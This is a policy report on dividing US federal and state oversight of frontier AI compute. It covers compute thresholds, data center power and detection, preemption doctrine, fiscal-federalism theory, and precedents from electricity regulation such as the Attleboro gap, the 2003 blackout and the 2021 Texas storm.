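# Federal or State Oversight of Frontier AI Compute

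## Frontier compute and the ways federations divide power

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems of their day. Companies train them on specialized chips that process enormous quantities of text and other data, usually for weeks or months, and adjust the model along the way. Companies then run the finished models for customers, a stage called inference, on much the same equipment. Frontier compute means the chips, data centers and power used to train and run these models.

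Governments have started to oversee AI through the compute it uses, but in a federation it is not obvious which level of government should do this. A federation divides lawmaking between a national government and those of its states, provinces or cantons, and neither level can abolish the other's powers on its own. In the United States, Congress controls foreign and interstate trade, while state and local authorities decide whether a data center may be built on a particular site. Some states have also passed their own laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress have proposed overriding them. Canada, Germany, Switzerland and Australia divide these powers differently. The European Union, which is not a federation, divides similar work between its central institutions and its member states.

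### What a training run needs

A training run starts with chips suited to the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all such chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the industry's hardware using satellite images, permits and company filings.

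Chips training a model must constantly exchange results, so developers pack tens of thousands or more into one site with fast networking and heavy cooling. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. The largest known site in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts it at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

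Power on that scale is hard to find. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks could draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. A site's average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity. Texas has 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

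Finally, the developer designs and trains the model, often without owning any of the equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user. Rules for data center owners and rules for model developers therefore often apply to different companies, which may answer to different state governments.

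### FLOP and compute thresholds

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in 2019, and GPT-4 took ten thousand times as many in 2023. The largest run on public record is SpaceXAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

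A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The US state laws on frontier AI, beginning with California's, use 10^26 and reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model above that threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. The 10^26 figure first appeared in a federal measure, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remains in state law.

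Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gave the usual reason for regulating AI by the number of operations used in training. Governments would prefer to regulate by capability, but often nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins. A compute threshold also exempts nearly the whole industry.

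That last advantage shrinks with time, because the threshold is fixed while training runs grow. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. At the higher American threshold, Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models by 2030.

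Training runs can also now cross the 10^26 FLOP line quickly. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4 each month, or about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, the site could have passed 10^26 in under a week. Colossus 2 now has about four times the capacity that the Atlanta site had then, and could pass 10^26 in under two days if its owner gave the whole site to one run. Real runs take longer because developers often split a site among many jobs. Still, if an overseer hears about a run a month after it starts, the model may already be finished.

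### Why regulators reach for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, credited Tim Hwang with an early account of compute's importance in 2018. They identified four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms and talent, the other ingredients of AI. Outsiders can detect it, its holders can withhold it, anyone with the specifications can measure it, and very few firms supply it.

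Frontier data centers can be detected because they are so large. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a 20,000-chip cluster, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, and Colossus 2 draws about fifty times that. Such a site needs land, cooling plant, a power connection and permits, all of which leave traces. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the organization, which has no legal powers, had located sites holding an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. That leaves more than half unlocated. Smaller sites are harder to find, and satellite images don't show what work is going on inside. Sastry and colleagues conceded that finding this out requires the data center's owner to monitor and report, which raises privacy problems.

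Chips can be withheld because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a government can block its export, as the United States did for advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. Algorithms are not physical, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are also easier to count than anything else in AI. An inspector can tally them and multiply by their rated speed, but there is no reliable unit for a research team's talent.

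Several steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on very few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines TSMC depended on. Belfield compared this with nuclear trade, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chain have one to three. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024.

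Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, examined in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to. Barnett found that the supply chain was still extremely concentrated and that most AI computing power was still in relatively few large data centers. But other changes are making compute a weaker point of control. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low end, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two years later; at the high end, about seven months later. Developers are also learning to spread training across separate clusters. A model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and letting a model compute for longer on each problem makes it more capable without adding to its training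 total.

These are serious objections to a compute threshold used as a prohibition. Barnett had in mind a halt that rival powers could verify, but allowed that close monitoring of training runs matters less where the law relies on liability or on reports from developers. The state laws are of this milder kind, so their threshold mainly has to identify the companies at the frontier. It will do that as long as those companies keep multiplying their compute, but it will miss a smaller developer that reaches last year's frontier with a tenth of the compute.

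### How a federation can assign a power

A constitution can give a power to the national government alone, as the US Constitution does with coining money and making treaties. Other powers are concurrent, meaning that both levels hold them. Congress and a state legislature can each tax the same income, for example. If national and state laws conflict, the national law normally prevails. A constitution may also reserve powers to the states. The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress and leaves the rest to the states or the people, while Canada's lists powers for both levels and leaves the rest to the federal government.

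In another arrangement, the central government writes the law and the states administer it. Germany's states, the Länder, carry out most federal statutes with their own officials, so the federal parliament can legislate without building a national agency to administer each law. Americans call their version cooperative federalism. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency sets limits for pollutants in the air, each state writes a plan to meet them, and the agency steps in where a state does not.

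### The American rules on overlap

Most disputes over state AI laws will depend on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption can be express, meaning Congress writes it into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to regulate airline prices, routes or services. Field preemption occurs when federal law covers a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state rules, even those that agree with it. For instance, a state may not add its own penalty for foreign nationals who fail to carry their federal registration papers.

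Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. If a federal rule required a developer to keep a test result secret and a state law required the developer to publish it, the federal rule would override the state law. Obstruction is harder to predict, since judges must first decide what the federal purpose was. In 2000 the Supreme Court threw out a state-law claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints.

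How much room a federal law leaves states depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor lets states be stricter, so a state may set a minimum wage higher than the federal one. A ceiling prevents this. For example, a state may not require a nutrition panel on packaged food that differs from the federal panel. Drafters often add a savings clause, which lists the state powers the law leaves intact. The Clean Air Act, for instance, says that states may adopt stricter emission limits for factories and power plants. These clauses protect less than they appear to, since the federal statute in the airbag case had one and the claim still failed.

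Where Congress has not displaced state law, states can regulate under their police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare that needs no specific grant. A state fire code that limits how much diesel a data center may store for its backup generators is an exercise of that power. Even when Congress has done nothing, courts use the dormant Commerce Clause to strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate commerce far more than they benefit the state. New Jersey, for example, could not close its landfills to other states' waste. Congress can lift this restriction by statute.

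Under the Constitution, Congress may not order state governments to carry out a federal program. It could not, for example, require local sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. It may offer states money, or let each state choose between running a program to federal standards and leaving it to a federal agency, as the Clean Air Act does with state plans. The German parliament can rely on the Länder to apply its statutes, whereas Congress must give the states a reason to take part or use federal staff.

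An overseer needs knowledge, staff and the will to act as well as legal authority. A state may have every right to inspect a data center but employ nobody who can tell a training run from ordinary cloud traffic, while a federal agency may have the engineers but be led by people who do not want the job. So for each oversight task, the question is which level of government has all four.

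## Breaking oversight into separate jobs

The choice between federal and state oversight of AI compute has to be made separately for each job. Blocking a shipment of chips to a smuggler, approving a power line and reading a developer's incident report take different laws, staff and amounts of time, so a government that does one of them well may be unsuited to the others. The economist Wallace Oates (2002) made the same point about government in general in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, arguing that the choice cannot be simply between centralizing and decentralizing.

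### Five jobs

Oversight of frontier compute divides into five jobs:

1. Controlling where chips go: deciding who may buy, export, resell or rent advanced AI chips, and catching people who get them anyway.
2. Permitting sites and power: deciding whether a data center may stand on a piece of land, and on what terms it may use water, run generators and connect to the grid.
3. Knowing who trains what, where and at what scale: keeping a current record of large training runs, with the developer, the data center and the FLOP.
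4. Checking developers' safety practices and incidents: reading what developers promise, finding out whether they do it, and investigating when something goes wrong.
5. Stopping a dangerous run or release: ordering a developer or a data center owner to halt, and making the order stick.

Knowing about training runs and checking safety practices are easy to confuse, and a developer may report on both in one document. Its report that it trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in Texas is part of the first job, while its account of how it tested whether that model could help with bioweapons is part of the second.

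Each oversight job applies to different companies. Chip controls apply to Nvidia and its distributors, permits to a site's builder and owner, and safety rules to the developer, which is often only a tenant. An order to stop a run may have to cover both the owner and the tenant, because either could keep the chips running.

The jobs also differ in speed and in how easily mistakes can be corrected. Permits and grid connections take months or years, while a stop order is of little use unless it comes within days. A county that wrongly approves a data center can still limit the site's generators later, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

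Some jobs depend on others. An official can't stop a run without knowing that it exists, or judge whether it is dangerous without some idea of the developer's safety practices. Governments that divide the jobs between them therefore need to share information.

### Four tests

Legal reach, the power to bind the company whose conduct matters, requires both a constitutional basis and a statute. Congress could regulate much of the AI industry under its power over interstate commerce, but a federal agency can do only what Congress has authorized. A county can refuse a building permit, but it has no authority over a developer that rents computers in another state.

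The information test is whether a government gets the right facts in time or can compel their disclosure. Voluntary requests often fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* describes an earlier federal pilot survey of 50 data centers, of which nine responded. In March 2026 the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried again with 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and answering was still voluntary.

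Staff and skill means having people who can understand the facts and act on them. Lenhart (2025), in *Do We Need a 'NIST for the States'*, warned that a state attorney general may have only a handful of lawyers to face a large AI company's legal team. States also lack diplomats to represent them where countries negotiate technical standards. Lenhart proposed a joint body, run by the states, to do the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Lenhart also described cuts at NIST itself, so the federal government may also lack the experts.

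Willingness to act is the hardest to judge from statutes. Officials may leave a power unused because they want the jobs and tax revenue, or because they disagree with the policy. Budgets and past enforcement are better evidence of willingness than speeches. Elections can quickly change officials' willingness, as they did when President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty on large training runs in 2025.

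A government that fails one test cannot do the job, but some failures are easier to fix. A legislature can hire engineers or make a survey mandatory, but it can't give itself a constitutional power, and it can't easily make a reluctant governor enforce a law.

### The economic theory of who should govern

Oates set out the standard theory in 1972. Under his decentralization theorem, letting each jurisdiction choose its own level of a public service is at least as good as setting one uniform national level, because preferences and costs vary from place to place. The theorem assumes that the service's benefits stay inside one jurisdiction and that it costs the same whether national or local government provides it.

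Suppose two states pay for inspections of data centers' backup generators, at a cost of 2 each. In State A the first inspection is worth 10 and each later one is worth 1 less than the one before, so the state stops at 8, when another would be worth only what it costs. In State B the first is worth 6, so the state stops at 4. A national rule requiring 6 inspections in each state gives A two too few and B two too many. Now suppose half the benefit of every inspection goes to people across the border, whom neither state counts. A stops at 6 and B at 2, so each does two too few, and the states do about as badly as the national rule. If more than half the benefit goes across the border, the national rule does better.

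Economists call such leaks spillovers. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates 2001) sorts pollution into three cases by how far it spreads. Here Qᵢ is environmental quality in place i, eᵢ is emissions there, and E is total national emissions.

- Qᵢ = g(eᵢ): only local emissions matter, as with the collection of household refuse. Local choice works well.
- Qᵢ = f(E): only the total matters, as with greenhouse gases. No single state controls its own outcome, so the center should set the standard.
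- Qᵢ = h(e₁, …, eₙ): the pattern of emissions across all places matters, as with acid rain. This is the commonest case and the messiest. Some central action or regional agreement helps, but a uniform standard is generally not the efficient one.

Frontier compute produces effects of all three kinds. Generator noise stays near the site. The cost of new power plants can spread across the states that share a grid. If someone uses a model to attack hospital computers, the patients may be far from where the developer trained it. Even a national government is too small to deal with such attacks alone, since the hospital may be abroad.

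The decentralization theorem compares local choice with a central government that must treat every region alike, but a national agency can vary its rules by region. Larger spillovers also do not always strengthen the case for centralizing. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that when local governments would spend more than the central government, residents can gain more from their neighbors' spending as spillovers grow.

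It also assumes away differences in cost and competence. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) take these into account in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*. As they read the theory, each issue belongs with the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its choices. The case for national rules is stronger where firms sell one product across the country and where expertise is scarce enough to be worth pooling, as at the Food and Drug Administration with its thousands of scientists. They treat this as a matter of degree, so a state may still have a role in a mostly national market.

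The theory also assumes that states pursue their residents' interests. Critics answer that states will weaken their rules to compete for investment, in a race to the bottom. Oates found the theory of this race inconclusive. In models where many small states compete with a full range of taxes and rules, competition leads them to efficient choices. But if a state can tax only mobile capital, each strict rule also drives away tax revenue, so the state sets its standards too low. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, disputed both the race to the bottom and spillovers as grounds for federal control.

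The evidence Oates collected mostly went against a race to the bottom among states. Smoke and soot were declining in many American cities well before Congress took charge of air quality in 1970. When the Reagan administration handed environmental duties back to the states in the 1980s, one study found no general decline in environmental quality, and another found that companies spent more on pollution control than earlier trends predicted. A third found that strict neighbors raised a state's spending, while lax neighbors had no effect.

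Later work points the other way, at least for enforcement. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found that states adjusted their enforcement of federal pollution law to what competing states were doing. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of surface mining and air pollution enforcement and found the lopsided pattern that the race theory predicts. In both studies states were enforcing federal standards, so a national rule doesn't end the competition if states decide how strictly to enforce it.

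Competition between states can also turn a federal minimum standard into something close to a maximum. Many states have passed laws that bar their agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, found that economic competition drove the spread of these laws.

None of this research concerns data centers, but a company choosing where to build one can play states off against each other much as a factory owner can. States can also fail in the opposite way, by setting overly strict rules to push unwanted sites onto their neighbors. The legal scholar Peter Swire described this in 1996 as a race to "undesirability".

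### From chips to days and megawatts

A sum shows what these tests are up against in practice. The size of a training run is

operations = chips × speed × utilization × seconds

where speed is the chip's rated FLOP per second and utilization is the share of it that the run achieves. Take 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, with 35 percent utilization. Together they do 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Dividing 10^26 by that gives about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

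The 35 percent is an assumption, within the 30 to 40 percent that interface's *From Chips to Grids* gives as typical for clusters shared by several clients. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts utilization in training near 80 percent, but that is the share of time the chips are busy, and chips counted as busy are often waiting for data. Putting 80 percent into the formula would give about 14 days.

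To estimate power use, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and network, and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one needs a little over 1.4 kilowatts, and the site draws about 140 megawatts. Epoch AI uses a combined multiplier of 2.44 for newer servers at peak load, which would raise the site's draw to about 170 megawatts.

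Nvidia's Rubin chip, now in full production, changes the answer. Nvidia rates it at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit, which stores each number less precisely. A 100-megawatt site can power 40,000 of them at 2.5 kilowatts each.

| 100,000 chips at 35% utilization | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Site power | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-class, 10^15 FLOP/s | 33 | 140 MW | 111 GWh |
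| Rubin, 16-bit | 8.3 | 250 MW | 50 GWh |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.9 | 250 MW | 11 GWh |

The 8-bit row matters most because, as far as Epoch AI's *Methodology* can establish, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Its estimate is probably too fast, since memory and networking rarely keep up with a chip's best rated speed. But the same amount of training now takes a fraction of the electricity it once did. A 50-megawatt site with 20,000 Rubin chips, which is small by current standards, could pass 10^26 FLOP in nine or ten days in 8-bit arithmetic, or about six weeks in 16-bit. A rule that finds training runs by looking for very big power customers would miss it.

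### What the meter and the permit file reveal

The utility that serves the 140-megawatt site knows precisely how much power the site draws, but cannot calculate from that how many FLOP its chips perform. The site might be running 100,000 H100s or 56,000 Rubins, which together can do about five times as much 8-bit arithmetic. The utility also does not know whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Utilities usually record a large customer's consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, and in hourly data training looks like any large, steady industrial load.

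Finer measurements of a site's power use can help reveal training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud data in which power use peaked within about 3 percent of the equipment's limit during training, but about 21 percent below it when serving customers. During training, thousands of chips also compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second and found that it could pick out nearly all training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them. They had no measurements from a real site, and other repetitive work can produce a similar rhythm. Batteries on the site can also smooth the rhythm away. Even a perfect detector would show only that some run was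 under way. It would not identify the developer or give a reliable FLOP count.

State and local governments already have a good deal of information about data center buildings. Data centers normally need air permits for their diesel backup generators, and the applications list the number and size of the generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. At the largest AI sites, however, backup capacity increasingly falls short of peak demand. Other permit applications may include blueprints and the owner's name. Water figures also help estimate cooling capacity. Epoch AI estimated 210.5 megawatts for a Google building in Omaha by measuring its cooling towers in an aerial photograph, and an estimate based on a permit listing the water flow through the towers was almost exactly the same.

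A state official who collected the air, water and building files for one site could estimate its power, put a rough upper limit on its chips, and spot a planned expansion before construction began. For one building at the Stargate site in Abilene, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The official still might not learn who was using the machines, since rental deals are often secret. The files are also held in separate offices, and some local governments don't publish theirs online.

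Federal customs declarations show chips entering the country and export licenses show some of them leaving, but neither follows a chip from one American data center to another. EIA has said that no source comprehensively measures how much electricity data centers use, and it has proposed an annual survey of sites of one megawatt or more, as Voltgrid News reported in *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The confidentiality law that would cover the answers allows only statistical use, so a federal safety official could not use them to look up a particular site. EIA can also get the same facts from one of its existing forms, the State Level Generator Air Permit Inventory Report, which draws on the states' own permit records.

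These files don't include the FLOP count, the developer's name or the purpose of the run. The developer has all three, and the cloud company that rents out the chips knows who its customer is and how many chips that customer is using. A government that wants those facts needs a law requiring the developer or the cloud company to provide them.

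## The electricity record

Electricity is the closest precedent for dividing the oversight of frontier compute. In both industries, an expensive plant in one state can serve customers in others, and a failure in one place can do damage far away. Federal and state governments have shared the oversight of electric power for more than a century, and some of their mistakes have a known dollar cost.

### A sale that no state could regulate

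In the 1880s, power companies began supplying homes with direct current, which they had to generate within a few miles of the customer, so city governments regulated them. Alternating current later let one large plant serve many towns. States began to take over regulation from the cities in 1907 (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025), and their utility commissions set the rates of companies that had no local competitor.

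The commissions ran into trouble when a company sold power across a state border. In 1917 the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company of Providence, Rhode Island, agreed to supply the Attleboro Steam & Electric Company in Massachusetts for 20 years at a fixed rate. Narragansett delivered the power at the state line, and the Attleboro company dismantled its own generating plant. Then costs rose, and Narragansett was soon losing money on the contract. Rhode Island's commission approved a higher rate in 1924 because it feared the loss would hurt the company's 70,000 local customers.

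In *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927), the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's increase in the price Narragansett charged Attleboro, calling it a direct burden on interstate commerce. Justice Sanford reasoned that if Rhode Island could raise the price to help its customers, Massachusetts could lower it to help its own. Only Congress could regulate such a sale, and it had passed no law on the subject. Justice Brandeis dissented. Less than 3 percent of Narragansett's power went to Attleboro, and he thought the state could stop a local company from favoring one buyer until Congress acted.

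For the next eight years, no one regulated interstate wholesale electricity prices. Lawyers call this the Attleboro gap, and it is the clearest American example of a jurisdictional gap. The Court has since softened the doctrine behind it. In 1983 it let Arkansas regulate the wholesale rates of a rural cooperative connected to the interstate grid, under the looser test that courts now use for the dormant Commerce Clause. A state that regulates a developer training its models elsewhere would therefore not automatically lose in court. But Sanford's worry would apply again if two states gave the developer contradictory orders about the same training run.

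### The line between wholesale and retail

Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and interstate wholesale sales, meaning sales to a buyer who will resell the power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) took over in 1977 and must keep these rates "just and reasonable". States kept authority over retail sales, wholesale sales that stay inside one state, and decisions about where to put power plants and lines. A data center that buys from its local utility normally pays a rate set by the state commission. If the utility bought that power from a generator in another state, FERC oversees the price the utility paid.

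Congress has occasionally influenced state regulation of electricity without replacing it. In 1978 it required state commissions to consider federal standards for retail service, such as rates that vary with the time of day, but left them free to reject every one. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1982 by five votes to four. Such a requirement is about as far as Congress can go in directing state regulators without taking over their field.

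FERC itself shifted the boundary between federal and state authority in 1996, when it ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to competing generators and sellers. Some of that transmission delivered power to retail customers, and the states considered it theirs to regulate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with FERC because power on the national grid moves in interstate commerce regardless of who buys it.

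Twenty years later the dispute was about demand response, in which customers are paid to go without power. Regional operators run auctions in which every accepted supplier receives the price of the last unit needed. Suppose buyers need 100 units, and the last one comes from a plant that bid $40. The total bill is $4,000. If a factory agrees to go without one unit for $35, and no other accepted offer is higher, the price of every unit falls to $35 and the total bill falls to $3,500, including the factory's payment.

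In 2011 FERC told wholesale market operators to pay customers who cut their electricity use the full auction price whenever doing so would save wholesale buyers money. Power generators objected that these were retail customers, whom only the states could regulate. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016). Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that FERC may regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates, but may never set the terms of a retail sale, however much that sale affects the wholesale market.

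The generators replied that a factory that pays $10 for a unit of power and passes up $5 for not using it has effectively paid $15, so FERC was raising retail prices. Kagan answered that a rate is what the customer pays. She added that the generators' argument would leave nobody able to regulate bids in a wholesale auction, since states cannot, and that Congress had written the 1935 act to prevent such a gap. FERC had also allowed each state to bar its own customers from taking part, which Kagan treated as strong evidence that it was not seizing state power.

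Three months later the Court stopped a state from intruding on federal authority over wholesale prices. Maryland wanted a new power plant in a congested part of the PJM market, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. It promised a developer a fixed price for 20 years, with Maryland's utilities making up the difference if the auction paid less. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*, all eight justices agreed that Maryland had substituted its own price for one that FERC had approved. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Invalidates Maryland Power Plant Subsidy Program*, Justice Ginsburg left states free to encourage new plants in ways that don't depend on the plants' wholesale market sales. New York and Illinois later paid nuclear plants for each megawatt-hour they produced without carbon emissions, and federal appeals courts upheld both programs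 in 2018.

The justices still disagreed about how to find the line between federal and state authority. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing, LLC*, Justice Sotomayor stressed that Congress had designed the two levels to depend on each other, so courts should not mistake ordinary friction for a conflict. Justice Thomas relied on the statute's text alone and described Maryland's subsidy as "fiddling with the effective" price. That phrase came from Justice Scalia's dissent in the demand response case, where the majority had refused to count an effective price as a price.

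These cases came 81 years after Congress drew the line. Dividing AI oversight by type of transaction, for example by giving training to one level of government and deployment to the other, would probably lead to the same kind of litigation each time the industry invents something that is partly both. In electricity, such disputes have decided which regulator oversees a new practice, but they have rarely left a practice without a regulator, because courts read the 1935 act as covering the whole business.

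### The 2003 blackout

The act gave FERC authority over prices but not over whether utilities ran their part of the grid safely. NERC, an industry body formed in 1968 after an earlier blackout, wrote reliability rules that utilities followed voluntarily. No state commission could inspect a utility in the next state, even though the two states shared a grid.

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. Its operators did not realize that they were losing major lines, several of which had sagged into trees. The failures stayed in northern Ohio for about an hour. After 4:05 p.m., they spread within about six minutes to Michigan, New York, Ontario and beyond. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people in eight states and Ontario and cost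 the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days.

The task force concluded that utilities could have prevented the blackout by following existing rules. Its first recommendation was to make those rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress did so in 2005. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organization, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

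In an unusual division of work, NERC's engineers draft the standards, and FERC can approve a standard or send it back but cannot write one itself. States may add their own reliability rules if these do not conflict with the federal ones, so the federal standards serve as a minimum. Congress also barred FERC and NERC from ordering anyone to build power plants or lines.

Serious enforcement began fairly quickly. Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million penalty after a 2008 blackout in Florida. The United States has not had another cascading failure on the scale of 2003, but such failures are so rare that this proves little either way. The years before 2003 offer a more useful lesson for AI. Everyone concerned knew that the rules were voluntary, and bills to make them mandatory had been before Congress since the late 1990s, but none passed until the 2003 blackout prompted Congress to act.

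### Texas and the February 2021 storm

The 1935 act covers interstate commerce, so most Texas utilities avoided federal rate regulation by keeping their lines inside the state. In 1976 one of them sent power to Oklahoma overnight, and other Texas utilities disconnected from that utility within hours. The dispute ended with orders that allowed a few links to other states but kept Texas outside federal rate regulation. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) now runs a grid serving about 90 percent of the state's demand. Its links to the neighboring American grid can carry about 800 megawatts.

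In mid-February 2021, freezing weather shut down power plants across Texas and neighboring states. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) compared how three grid operators fared.

| Grid operator | Largest deliberate cut | Duration of cuts |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 20,000 MW | nearly three days |
| Southwest Power Pool | 2,718 MW | just over four hours |
| Midcontinent operator (southern area) | 700 MW | just over two hours |

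More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, mostly because of the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated losses to the Texas economy of $80 billion to $130 billion, at least eight times the American cost of the 2003 blackout, although the two estimates do not cover the same costs.

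Isolation explains part of the difference between the grids. The neighboring operators imported thousands of megawatts from farther east, while Texas's links, even at full capacity, would have covered about 4 percent of its shortfall. Texas's immediate neighbors were short of power too, so more links to them would not have solved the problem alone, but would have given Texas a route to the surplus farther east. In a study requested by Congress, NERC later found that 35 gigawatts of additional links between regions would make the national grid more reliable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026), 14 of those gigawatts were at the edge of the Texas grid.

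But the grid's isolation did not cause the plants to freeze. Texas's exemption covers rates, not reliability, so NERC's mandatory standards applied there. At the time of the storm, none of those standards required generators to protect their equipment against cold. Staff at FERC and NERC had recommended such protection after a similar Texas freeze in 2011. The state legislature responded by requiring reports on winter preparations but did not require the preparations. Both levels of government had ten years' warning, and neither used its authority to require cold protection. FERC and NERC counted four cold spells in ten years that had endangered the grid.

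Texas also had a gap within its own government. One state commission regulates power companies and another regulates gas producers, and nobody had made sure that the two industries knew what they needed from each other. Most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not on any list of customers to protect from outages, so utilities cut their power during the emergency. Power plants then received less gas and produced less electricity.

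The exemption affected prices most directly. During the crisis the state commission held the wholesale price at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and the market's independent monitor said it had kept the price there for 32 hours too long. The monitor first estimated the excess charges at $16 billion. FERC, which can review wholesale charges elsewhere, could not review these. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the state commission's orders in 2024.

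Texas then moved faster than Washington. Within four months its legislature required power plants and key gas facilities to prepare for winter, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In December 2022, another cold spell forced utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas, including the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, to cut power, while ERCOT got through without blackouts. FERC did not approve a federal standard requiring freeze protection until February 2023, twelve years after the first warning. Texas, acting alone, could correct its mistake quickly once it wanted to, but it had also been free to ignore the problem for a decade, which harmed its own residents.

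### A federal siting power that has built nothing

A transmission line through four states may need approval from all four, and any one of them can refuse. In 2005 Congress gave FERC a backstop power to approve lines in corridors that the Secretary of Energy had designated as in the national interest. FERC could act if a state had "withheld approval for more than one year". More than twenty years later, FERC has not approved any lines under this power.

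The courts soon narrowed the federal power. FERC had read "withheld approval" to include a refusal, but in 2009 a federal appeals court held that it meant only a failure to decide, so a state could defeat the federal power by refusing promptly. In 2011 another appeals court struck down the only two corridors the Department of Energy had designated, because the department had not properly consulted the affected states.

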